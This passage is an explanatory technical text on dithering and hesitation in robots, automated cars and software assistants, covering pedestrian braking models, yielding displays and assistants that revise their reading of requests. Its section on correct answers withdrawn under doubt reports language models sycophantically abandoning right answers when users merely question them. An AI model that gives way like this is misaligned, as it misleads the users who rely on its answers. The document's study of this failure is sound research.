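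4. Switch only if q exceeds the threshold and the robot can complete the change, with time for the person to respond, before they meet. Make the change in one clear movement and do not switch back unless safety requires it.
5. If q exceeds the threshold but there is too little time, slow down or stop and leave the person room to choose.

As with margins and holding times, the collision check overrides all of these steps.

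## What a stop or a hesitation tells people nearby

When a robot has too little time to change sides, it can stop and leave the person room to choose. The person still has to work out whether the robot is yielding, has broken down, or is pausing before it carries on. They can walk in the first two cases, but in the third the robot may set off just as they do.

The airport cleaning robot in *Walking with Robots*, described earlier, stopped as a mother and child approached. It didn't need to, because it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it. When it started again, it turned slightly towards them as they hurried past. People who step around an obstacle show others where they are about to go, and pedestrians normally adjust to that, but the robot moved into the path the mother and child had just chosen.

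A person nearby can work out only part of why a robot stopped from how long it stays still. Suppose a brief pause, yielding and a breakdown start out equally likely, brief pauses last two seconds on average and vary at random, and the other two kinds of stop last much longer. The chance that the stop is a brief pause falls to 16 per cent after two seconds and 6 per cent after four. Waiting longer doesn't help the person tell yielding from a breakdown, and it can mislead the robot, which may take the person's stillness as permission to go.

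In another scene, the robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The man at the front stepped forward and two women behind him moved back to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled slightly from side to side, and stayed there even when one of the women widened the gap. Its steering wheel turned all the way right, then all the way left, and it went around the queue instead, so the third person had to move again. Video can't show whether the software was dithering or had found no acceptable path. The researchers picked noteworthy moments from six hours of recordings, so the study doesn't show how common such scenes are.

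A robot that is actually stuck may need to alert people nearby. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, staged this with a mock delivery robot. When it met an obstacle it supposedly couldn't identify, a pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read what was wrong. In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. Adding a waving flagpole did not significantly increase engagement. An unobtrusive signal avoids disturbing passers-by who don't need it, but a robot that depends on their help may wait a long time.

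### Hesitation as a deliberate signal

People often settle who goes first by hesitating. When two people reach for the same object, the way one person's hand slows can show the other that they are unsure. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, recorded human reaching motions and extracted an acceleration profile, the pattern of speeding up and slowing down, from the hesitant ones. A robot arm then followed this profile when it conflicted with a person over a shared resource. Industrial robots typically stop abruptly in that situation. Both responses avoid a collision, but they differ in what the person can read from the movement.

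Moon began with a pilot experiment and six online surveys, which showed that people see hesitation in robot movements copied from hesitant humans. Two further studies tested the hesitation profile, the second in a task that people shared with the robot. People recognised the hesitation both when watching the robot arm and when working alongside it. But compared with abrupt stops, it did not significantly change what they thought of the robot or how well the team performed.

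Moon's later work, *Negotiating with robots*, had better results. It describes the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, also presented in the article by Moon and colleagues mentioned earlier, which produces hesitant movements in real time so that person and robot can respond to each other. In experiments designed to provoke frequent conflicts over resources, this exchange could settle the conflicts faster and significantly improve the outcome of the task without endangering the person. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the robot kept reacting to the person after its first hesitation, but the experiments were years apart and may have differed in other ways.

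### What observers see in a hesitant arm

Two projects from 2026 study hesitant motion in more detail, but only one tested what observers understand. Dance2Hesitate, a dataset by Bangalore Raghu and colleagues, contains 66 recordings of eleven dancers guiding a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. It also contains 84 recordings of fourteen dancers making the reach with their own arms, and 70 in which they express extreme hesitancy with their whole bodies. The start and target of each reach were fixed, so differences in the movement should come mainly from the hesitancy. But the labels record what the dancers meant to express, and the project has not yet shown that observers would pick out the same three levels.

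In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people four animated clips of a robot arm approaching an object, designed to look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful. The hesitant arm approached slowly, paused five times and drew back three times by 5 centimetres. When people described it in their own words, the most common word was "confused". When they were then asked to choose a label, 34 chose hesitant and 14 chose fearful.

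The researchers then changed one feature of the hesitant motion at a time and asked viewers which of two clips looked more hesitant. The rest of the 55 viewers saw no difference or no hesitancy.

| Version that looked more hesitant | Chose it | Chose the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Five retreats instead of one | 54 | 1 |
| Retreats of 15 cm instead of 3 cm | 42 | 8 |
| Gentler acceleration towards the object | 37 | 5 |
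| Pauses of 2.5 seconds instead of 0.6 | 36 | 5 |

More retreats, longer pauses and a gentler approach also made the fearful arm look more fearful, so a designer can't rely on these features alone to distinguish hesitation from fear. The four clips played side by side, so people could assign some labels by elimination. The labels didn't include "letting me go first" or "broken". People can evidently see that an arm is hesitant, but the study doesn't show whether they would know how to respond.

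A dithering robot arm, whose plan keeps switching, would advance, pause and draw back much as it would in a deliberate hesitation. An observer might well call it hesitant, and be right that something is unsettled, but still not know who should go first. A deliberate hesitation needs to end in a way people can rely on, with the arm either withdrawing or carrying on.

### How braking shows that a car is yielding

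A pedestrian at the kerb can judge a car's distance d and speed v. Dividing one by the other gives the time gap, which is how long the car would take to arrive if it kept its speed:

τ = d / v

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, build on earlier findings that pedestrians decide in two stages. While the car is far away, they mainly judge whether the gap is long enough. If they decide it isn't, they will cross only once the car shows clear signs of yielding. The model represents those signs by the rate at which the gap changes:

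dτ/dt = −a d / v² − 1

Here a is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. At constant speed the rate is −1, so the gap shrinks by one second every second. If the car brakes steadily so as to stop exactly at the pedestrian, a is −v²/(2d) and the rate is −½. The gap therefore keeps shrinking until the car stops, even though the driver or software has decided to yield. The gap grows only if the car brakes more than twice as hard.

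In the model, the pedestrian looks at the car once a second and may decide to cross at each look. The chance of doing so is

α = 0.37 / (1 + exp(−1.7 (dτ/dt − 0.5))) + 0.63 / (1 + exp(−1.2 (τ − 5)))

The left-hand term depends on how the gap is changing, and the right-hand term depends on its length. The chance that the pedestrian has decided to cross builds up with each look and equals 1 minus the product of all the (1 − α) values. The table applies this to a car 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, with looks at zero, one and two seconds.

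| What the car does | Speed after 2 s | Time gap after 2 s | Chance the pedestrian has decided to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 10 m/s | 2 s | 27% |
| Brakes at 1.25 m/s², to stop at the pedestrian | 7.5 m/s | 3 s | 39% |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s | 5 s | 82% |

After two seconds of firm braking, the third car still has 25 metres left and can ease off to 0.5 m/s². If the first car only starts to yield at that point, it has 20 metres left and needs the full 2.5 m/s² just to stop in time, and its gap will still be shrinking. Braking that hard would have been a clear signal two seconds earlier, but by then it is barely one.

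Amann and colleagues used the model to choose a car's movements in simulation. In their three worked examples, the car started at 10 metres per second. When the pedestrian was 40 metres away, the car yielded and braked firmly enough to make the gap grow for a time. At 30 metres, it drove on. The worst option at that distance was a short burst of hard braking, which was uncomfortable and too ambiguous to make the pedestrian much more likely to cross. At 90 metres, the gap was already long enough, so the car needed no signal.

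The researchers took the model's parameters from studies of real pedestrians, but they haven't tested the planner on people. The simulated pedestrian also treats every look at the car as the first, so the model can't represent someone who stops believing the braking after seeing the car brake, speed up and brake again.

### Twenty-three pedestrians who hesitated

In *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, Elayan and Kontar (2025) searched overhead video for pedestrians who hesitated near cars. The video showed four intersections with traffic lights in Washington, DC, where automated cars were making left turns. They counted a pedestrian as hesitating if the person was walking faster than 0.5 metres per second, slowed down for several video frames and then sped up again, all with a left-turning vehicle within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, 14 near human-driven vehicles and 9 near automated ones.

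These counts don't show which kind of vehicle makes people hesitate more, because the study doesn't give the number of pedestrians who met each kind. If there were 1,400 encounters with human-driven cars and 90 with automated ones, the rates would be 1 per cent and 10 per cent. With 140 and 90 encounters, both would be 10 per cent. Elayan and Kontar find nine cases worrying given how few automated vehicles were in the data (28 identifiers, half of them with only partial paths). That is a good reason to count the encounters, but the rates are unknown without that count. The definition also includes people who slowed for other reasons, such as another pedestrian in the way.

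They attribute this to the automated cars giving too little visible sign of yielding. In several cases the pedestrian began to slow as the automated car entered the intersection, and kept slowing even though the car made no sudden movement. Human drivers often slowed noticeably near the stop line, and the pedestrian then walked on. Across all left turns, the automated cars generally started slowing earlier than human drivers, but more smoothly. This fits the braking model, in which the time gap can keep shrinking when a car brakes gently. The explanation rests on a handful of cases, though.

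### Lights, messages and confidence displays

A car can also show its intention on an external display, using lights, symbols or words. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the words "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" on 32 people in virtual reality. When the car yielded, it approached at 7 metres per second, began to brake 15 metres away and stopped. Participants rated how safe they felt and how much attention they paid to the surrounding traffic, both from 0 to 10.

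| When the car displayed "WALK" | Time spent hesitating | Sense of safety | Attention to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.62 s | 6.44 | 7.31 |
| Within 25 metres of the pedestrian | 4.23 s | 7.47 | 6.25 |
| Only when the two parties' intentions seemed to conflict | 3.45 s | 7.66 | 7.00 |

The paper also gives 2.63 seconds for the last hesitation time and doesn't explain the difference. Both displays shortened hesitation whichever figure is correct. The fixed-distance display also seems to have drawn attention away from the road, where a human-driven car was coming the other way. "WALK" is a risky message in that setting because the car displaying it doesn't control the other cars. A message such as "STOPPING FOR YOU" would describe only what that car controls.

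At every frame, the software behind the selective display scored how well the car's and pedestrian's intentions fitted together. It showed the message if the score was below 0.9 and both seemed likely to wait or both seemed likely to go. An engineer who copies this rule should add a margin or a minimum display time, because the message could blink if the score hovers around 0.9.

#### When the message and the motion disagree

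In the same experiment, the fixed-distance display lit up at 25 metres, but the car didn't brake until 15. For about 1.4 seconds, people saw "WALK" on a car still coming at full speed. Sun and colleagues did not measure the effect of this mismatch separately, but they cite earlier research in which inconsistent signals confused or distracted pedestrians and undermined their trust and sense of safety. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies, which found that simple messages can make people trust a car too much when the car makes a mistake or its display malfunctions.

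The more harmful mismatch is a car that displays a message that it will stop and then doesn't, because the pedestrian may step in front of it. A car that stops without a message only delays the pedestrian. The message should therefore come on only when the car has committed to stopping and has visibly begun to brake. A missing message can also mislead people. Amann and colleagues cite an argument that once people expect a car to display a message when it is yielding, they may take a blank display to mean that it isn't.

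#### Showing how sure the car is

Luo and colleagues asked whether a car should also show pedestrians how confident it is. In virtual reality, 26 people encountered a car that showed high or low confidence either by displaying "Pedestrian Detected" with a figure of 90 or 20 per cent while braking smoothly, or by braking irregularly. In the low-confidence version of the irregular braking, it slowed from 11 to 2 metres per second, sped up to 7 and then stopped. The car always yielded, though participants didn't know it would, and it projected a green crossing onto the road once it stopped.

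People found the display clearer than the irregular motion, felt safer with it and trusted the car more. Nineteen preferred the display, though four people mistook its percentage for the battery level. Seven interpreted the irregular motion as uncertainty or hesitation, three thought it was a system error and three thought the car was changing its mind. A planner that dithers between yielding and going would produce much the same motion, so these reactions are some of the most direct evidence of how dithering looks to pedestrians.

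The case for displaying a percentage is weaker than these results suggest. The car with the display also braked smoothly, and this may explain part of its advantage. No version of the car braked smoothly and displayed only its decision to yield, so it is unclear whether the percentage added anything. One participant said they would cross at 90 per cent and wait at 20, although the car stopped in both cases. Another wanted to know only "whether I can cross". The figure also stayed fixed throughout each encounter, whereas a real estimate would change as the car approached.

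### Making a stop readable

An engineer can start by giving each kind of stop its own appearance and condition for moving again. The table is a proposal based on the scenes and experiments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The advice on lifts comes from *Walking with Robots*.

| Why the robot has stopped | How it can show this | When it may move again |
|---|---|---|
| It is yielding | Brake early and stop short of the person's path | When the person has passed or has clearly declined to go |
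| It is choosing a new path | Slow down instead of stopping, if there is room | Slowly, after checking that nobody has begun to walk around it |
| It is waiting for something else, such as a lift | Stand where people waiting for a lift would stand | When the lift arrives and the way in is clear |
| It needs help | Show a steady light or message saying that it will not move | After a visible or audible warning |

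A robot that yields has to commit to it, because people act on the signal. If the robot's estimate of intent changes while someone is crossing, it should keep waiting.

A signal also has to last long enough for people to see it. If a pedestrian glances at the car once a second, as in the braking model, a cue that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 30 per cent chance of coinciding with a glance. A cue that lasts for one replanning cycle, at twenty cycles a second, has a 5 per cent chance. A one-second cue is certain to coincide with one glance and a two-second cue with two, so a minimum of about two seconds is a reasonable starting point for tests. Like the holding times described earlier, this minimum needs an exemption for emergencies. If the car can't stop after all, it should withdraw the yielding message at once and sound a warning.

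The display should show the decision, not the raw estimate of intent. In the five-observation corridor example, a display of the robot's belief would read 60, 50, 40, 50 and 60 per cent within a quarter of a second. Smoothing would make the number legible, but it would still be the wrong thing to show. A car may estimate only a 20 per cent chance that someone wants to cross and still be certain to stop for them, and that person needs to know it will stop. Engineers can check for flicker by logging the displayed message alongside the chosen plan and counting how often the message changes in each encounter.

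## Software assistants that keep changing their reading of a request

A software assistant dithers when it acts as if the request had changed, even though the user has supplied little or no new information. While tidying a spreadsheet, it may merge two columns, split them and merge them again. It may also ask for a date that the user gave three messages earlier, or withdraw a correct answer because the user asks whether it is sure.

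Some loops resemble dithering but don't involve intent. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a coding agent that tried and failed 183 times to replace text in one file before reaching its cost limit. Its goal stayed the same, so a better reading of the request would not have helped. The paper separately counts cases where an agent undoes an edit that had worked, which is closer to dithering. But agents can undo and redo work even when nobody is talking to them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote a program to improve it. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier.

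*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) measures reversals in coding agents by counting the code elements that exist after one turn, are missing after a later one, and exist again after a third. To find the cause, an engineer can have the assistant write down its current reading of the request beside each change.

| What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same action keeps failing and the reading stays the same | Tool error |
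| The work alternates but the reading stays the same | Two solutions of nearly equal merit |
| Both alternate, with no new message from the user | Unstable intent estimate |
| The reading changes after a message that adds no information | Overreaction to doubt |
| The reading changes once, after a real change of request | None: the revision is justified |

The reading that an assistant writes down may not match what drives its actions. An engineer can check by rerunning the task from the same point with a correct, fixed statement of the request. If the reversals continue, an unstable reading is not the only cause.

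### When to do nothing, ask or act

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described one called LookOut, which worked with Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was intermediate, it asked whether they wanted to schedule one, and if it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in the details for the user to edit.

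The two thresholds depend on the loss from each outcome. Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 10, and a question has a loss of 1 and reveals what the user wants. By the formula used for the robot at the doorway, the assistant should act without asking when its belief is above 0.9. If the user can undo the action, reducing the loss from an error to 2, this threshold falls to 0.5. The lower threshold depends on the loss if the assistant does nothing when the user wanted help. If that loss is 4, asking is better than doing nothing when the belief is above 0.25.

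| Cost of a wrong action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| 2, because the user can undo it | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |

If undo reduced the loss from an error below about 1.3, asking a question would never be worthwhile. But undo helps only when the user notices the error. If they miss half of the errors and each missed error carries a loss of 10, the average loss is 6 and the threshold for acting is 0.83.

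Horvitz points out that the harm from an unwanted action, or from failing to help, depends on the situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone who is concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, so the assistant can act with less certainty. LookOut also waited before offering help so that the user had time to read the message, and it waited longer when the message was long.

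When LookOut couldn't identify a specific day, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain, to avoid undoing work later. This is similar to a robot making a small early turn, which is already useful and easy to reverse.

LookOut decided what to do as the user read each message. An assistant that reconsiders one request at every step of a long task could alternate between asking and acting as its belief rises above and falls below 0.9, so it needs a margin around that threshold. It also needs to remember the user's answers, or it may ask the same question twice. Horvitz includes a memory of recent interactions among his principles.

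### Measuring flicker while a person is still speaking

Live translation has a well-defined measure of this kind of revision. A system that translates the sentence afresh after every spoken word can show text early, but it often has to delete words that people have already read. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) calls the number of deleted words erasure. Dividing the total by the length of the final translation gives normalised erasure:

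NE = (1/J) Σ ( |oᵢ₋₁| − |LCP(oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁)| )

Here oᵢ is the text on screen after i spoken words, and J is the number of words in the final translation. LCP is the longest common prefix, the opening words that the old and new texts share. Everything after those words in the old text counts as deleted.

*Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which a system translates a seven-word German sentence about drugs that may slow cancer. After the fourth word, the system replaces "Medicines" with "drugs", which deletes one word. It then changes "may" to "could" and back to "may". Each change also deletes all the words that follow, so the first deletes three words and the second deletes four. A last correction deletes five. Dividing the 13 deletions by the eight words in the final translation gives a normalised erasure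 of 1.625.

One remedy is to hold back the newest words. After i words of German, the system shows at most i − k words of English, and it shows the whole translation once the sentence ends. Applied to the same example, the rule gives these results:

| Words held back (k) | Words deleted | Normalised erasure | German words heard before any text appears | Average number heard before an English word is final |
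|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1.625 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 5.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.25 |

Holding back three words removes all the flicker. The first word appears three German words later, but on average a word becomes final only half a word later, because most of the early text would have changed anyway. In a longer sentence, the delay would usually affect more of the text.

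Arivazhagan and colleagues also biased each new translation towards the previous one, which works like hysteresis. They counted a system as making few revisions if its normalised erasure was below 0.2, meaning it revised fewer than one word in every five. Systems limited to that level performed as well as or better than purpose-built systems that could never revise, so a few corrections were worth allowing. *Improving Stability in Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) instead caps the number of words the system may revise.

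An engineer could apply the same measure to a plan or draft that an assistant updates while the user types. It penalizes edits to long documents too heavily, because one word inserted at the top counts as deleting everything below it. Counting changed lines is fairer. As with a robot's plan switches, the engineer should separately count returns to abandoned text, such as changing "may" to "could" and back.

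### Correct answers withdrawn under doubt

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how often language models change an answer when a user questions it. Ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user then challenged each answer with one of five set phrases. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The rate of change varied widely by phrase. It was 24 per cent after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57 per cent after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

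The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right. GPT-4, for example, changed 10 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. About 88 in every 100 of its first answers were correct, so it lost about nine and could gain at most three or four.

A user's doubt is some evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose people question half of the wrong answers they receive and a tenth of the right ones. A challenge then multiplies the odds of an error by five, so an assistant that was 95 per cent sure of its answer should be 79 per cent sure after the challenge. That drop justifies checking the answer again, but not reversing it.

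These 2023 models are long out of date, but reversals remain a problem. *Who Flips?* (June 2026) found that seven frontier models differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers when given a counterargument, and that their ordinary accuracy did not reflect this difference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models in October. They matched each replay with a control that omitted the user's challenge, so that they could separate the challenge's effect from the model's ordinary variation.

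In these tests, answers were several times more likely to change when the model was close to undecided, as the behavior of a planner near a tie would suggest. But in the most affected cases, about half of the reversals were on questions where the model had been certain, so a margin around one half would not prevent them all. The models' ranking also depended on how the user challenged them. Those that resisted a user who asserted the opposite answer did not necessarily resist one who only expressed doubt.

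A single reversal rate also doesn't show whether the model was right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore uses two tests. In the first, the model starts with a correct answer and should keep it when the user objects without giving new information. In the second, it starts with a wrong answer and should change it when the user supplies relevant evidence. Training a model not to give in can make it worse at the second test, much as a wide margin makes a robot slow to respond to a real change of mind.

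Neither test counts repeated reversals, but SYCON Bench does, according to *FIGS* (2026). It puts the model through five rounds of objections and records the round in which the model first changes its position and the total number of changes. However, the simulated user never gives a valid reason to change, so a model that ignored every objection would get a perfect score.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

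People often leave details out of a request and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording introduced by splitting the instructions explains little of the loss.

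The models' best runs were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace this partly to models that gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept relying on those assumptions even after the user had supplied the facts. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and give up a well-supported answer too easily, so it needs to track which points came from the user and which it assumed.

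Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the test harder in July by having users change details and switch tasks as well. Each conversation had six changes over seven turns and ended with a request whose correct answer was already known. The results for GPT 5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, were:

| Task | Whole request at once | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
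| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Search | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 80.0% |

Switching tasks did the most harm in mathematics. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5 per cent after two switches, compared with 97.0 per cent after two changed details. Some of the other losses were not caused by misreading the user. The older GPT 5.1's score on software repair fell from 72 per cent to zero, and Tack and colleagues report that the model easily reached its limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

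Changes to a request lower performance much more than the length of the conversation does, according to *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a control conversation with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 for conversations with changes. In the hardest version, the share of tasks that eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed fully fell from about 60 per cent to between 18 and 26 per cent. The loss isn't inevitable in every setting. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance when answering questions from retrieved documents.

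### Clarifying questions and when they help

An assistant that lacks a detail can ask for it, but the answer helps less once the work is under way. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from task instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The models used were already being replaced when the study appeared in May.

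| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An assistant should therefore settle the goal before it does much else. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about input data keeps its value until about halfway through a task. In their figures, though, most of the benefit seems to have gone by 30 per cent, and some of the groups were small. Very late information was worse than none, perhaps because the agent had to fit it to work it had already done.

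In a separate test, the models rarely asked at the best time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models ask poor questions too. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in web browsers. The average completion score fell from 0.689 to 0.441 when simulated users phrased the tasks in their own words. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 per cent of them were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not reverse the drop.

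The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor target. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions about software engineering requests can waste the user's effort and add irrelevant material to the conversation. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to ask. In October, its agent asked questions about 85.6 per cent of vague requests and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases, including requests that were already complete. Other methods that asked at a similar rate were sometimes much less accurate.

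### Changing course without starting again

When a user changes a request partway through, an assistant can waste effort by discarding work that is still valid. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60 per cent of the way through 165 web tasks. In April, the best of their six models, Claude Opus 4.5, met the final request in about 55 per cent of the tasks where the user added a requirement. Most of its successes came within ten actions of the interruption. All six models took about as many actions as in uninterrupted runs but generated more text, in one case about 1,700 more tokens (words or parts of words) per task.

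*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studied how an agent should decide which earlier results to keep when its reading of a request changes. Suppose it has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user also asks for reviews, all three results remain valid. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the results of both filters are out of date, because the rating filter was applied to hotels in the old location. A model that checks only the rating filter may wrongly keep its result, because the user's minimum rating hasn't changed.

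Chowdhury has the model classify the change once, and ordinary code then follows the dependencies between steps. On a set of simulated travel tasks, keeping all the work that was still valid, and only that work, cost 43 per cent less than starting again. GPT-4o recovered 44 per cent of the possible savings when it judged each step separately. When it classified the change once, it recovered all of them for messages in a standard form and 90 per cent for reworded ones. The method needs a record of which requirements each step used, and Chowdhury tested it only with older models and generated messages. It also can't reverse an action with outside effects, such as a payment.

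### Recording, undoing and reopening decisions

Unlike a robot in a corridor, a software assistant can ask a question in words and can often undo an action completely. But the user often can't see its plan forming. A pedestrian can watch a robot drift towards one wall and respond before it has gone far, while a user may see nothing until the assistant has changed forty files. LookOut partly addressed this by letting users hold the pointer over its icon to read a summary of what it intended to do.

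A written statement of the current request does more, since the user can correct it and the assistant can consult it at each step. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a report by calendar quarter before it discovers that the user meant financial quarters. A record for that task might look like this:

| Point | Current reading | Basis | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
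| Quarters | Financial | The user's answer | The user changes it |
| Currency | Euros | Assumption | Any evidence points the other way |
| Total sales | €4.2 million | Calculated from the sales file | The file changes or a new calculation differs |

Zhang and colleagues tested a record of this kind, which lists the active requirements and removes any conclusions that depended on a withdrawn one. These are its scores with one model, Qwen3.5-122B, in September 2026:

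| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation with older parts condensed | 0.392 |
| The conversation and the record | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list of requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

Summaries may have helped so little because they can preserve both the old wish and the new one. But the record was not clearly better than a plain recap that used the same amount of computation. Even a perfect list left a large gap, so out-of-date material in the conversation may still affect the answer. Starting afresh with only the current request and the valid results might help more. Chowdhury did something similar with GPT-5, replacing the full message history with a note of what was done and what remained, and the success rate rose from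 11 to 52 per cent.

The evidence for the other remedies varies.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Statement of the current request | Tested, with partial success. Correct reminders raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries from 65 to 75 per cent after task switches (Tack and colleagues) |
| Separate model that rewrites the conversation as one clear instruction | Tested, and reduced the losses |
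| One well-chosen question | Tested. Early answers about the goal helped most, and forced questions did not recover the loss |
| Keeping valid work after a change | Tested in simulation, with large savings |
| Saved checkpoints and reversible steps | Supported by the cost threshold and by evidence of editing errors, but not tested directly in these studies |
| Conditions for reopening a settled point | Tested for changes to a task, but not for expressions of doubt |

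The separate model in the second row comes from *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

The case for checkpoints is that models are unreliable at repeated editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) found that the frontier models of the time, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over 20 interactions. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (July 2026) found that, over eight turns, six models broke previously correct behaviour in 40 to 73 per cent of coding tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. An assistant that undoes a change by rewriting the text may therefore add new errors, which restoring a saved copy avoids.

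A workable set of conditions for reopening a settled point, which still needs testing as a whole, would be:

1. If the user changes a requirement, update the record and recheck only the work that depends on it.
2. If new evidence contradicts a point, reopen it, whether or not the user has complained.
3. If the user only expresses doubt, check the answer once and show the working. Change the answer only if the check gives a different result.
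4. Before a step that can't be undone, such as sending an email, show the user any assumption that could change it and wait for confirmation.

The fourth condition can look like a failure in a test. Li and colleagues describe an agent that stopped before sending a job offer because the user had asked to confirm a fixed price first. The automatic checker failed the agent for not sending the offer, but the simulated user gave it five out of five. In 11.2 per cent of the cases where agents lost points, they had stopped at the user's request, so a test of these conditions should count these stops as successes.

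## How assertive to make a road vehicle, and how to test the setting

A car that gives way to everyone can spend most of its time standing still. Suppose people cross in front of it at random moments, λ of them per second on average, and the car needs a gap of T seconds to get through. Its average wait is

(exp(λT) − λT − 1) / λ

With T at five seconds, the wait grows very quickly as the street gets busier.

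| Average time between people | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 3.6 s |
| 2 s | 17 s |
| 1 s | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.5 s | 3 hours |

The car doesn't need everyone to give way. If one person arrives every second and half of them let the car go first, the wait falls from 2.4 minutes to 17 seconds.

People who know that a car will always stop have little reason to let it go first. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, some just for fun. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same argument to cyclists, who could ride in the middle of the lane knowing that the car behind them has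 no drunk or distracted driver.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) calls this the freezing robot problem, although here the car stops because people take advantage of it, not because its predictions rule out every path.

### Sequential Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must decide whether to swerve. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) turns this single decision into a series, in a game called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same spot along different lines of squares. Each turn, both simultaneously choose to move two squares (continue) or one (slow). They can't steer, stop completely or communicate except through their speed. Slowing loses time, and a collision is much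 worse.

Either party could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so the solution is a mixed strategy. Each party chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by choosing differently. The value of an early choice depends on what would happen later, so the calculation starts at the meeting point and works backwards.

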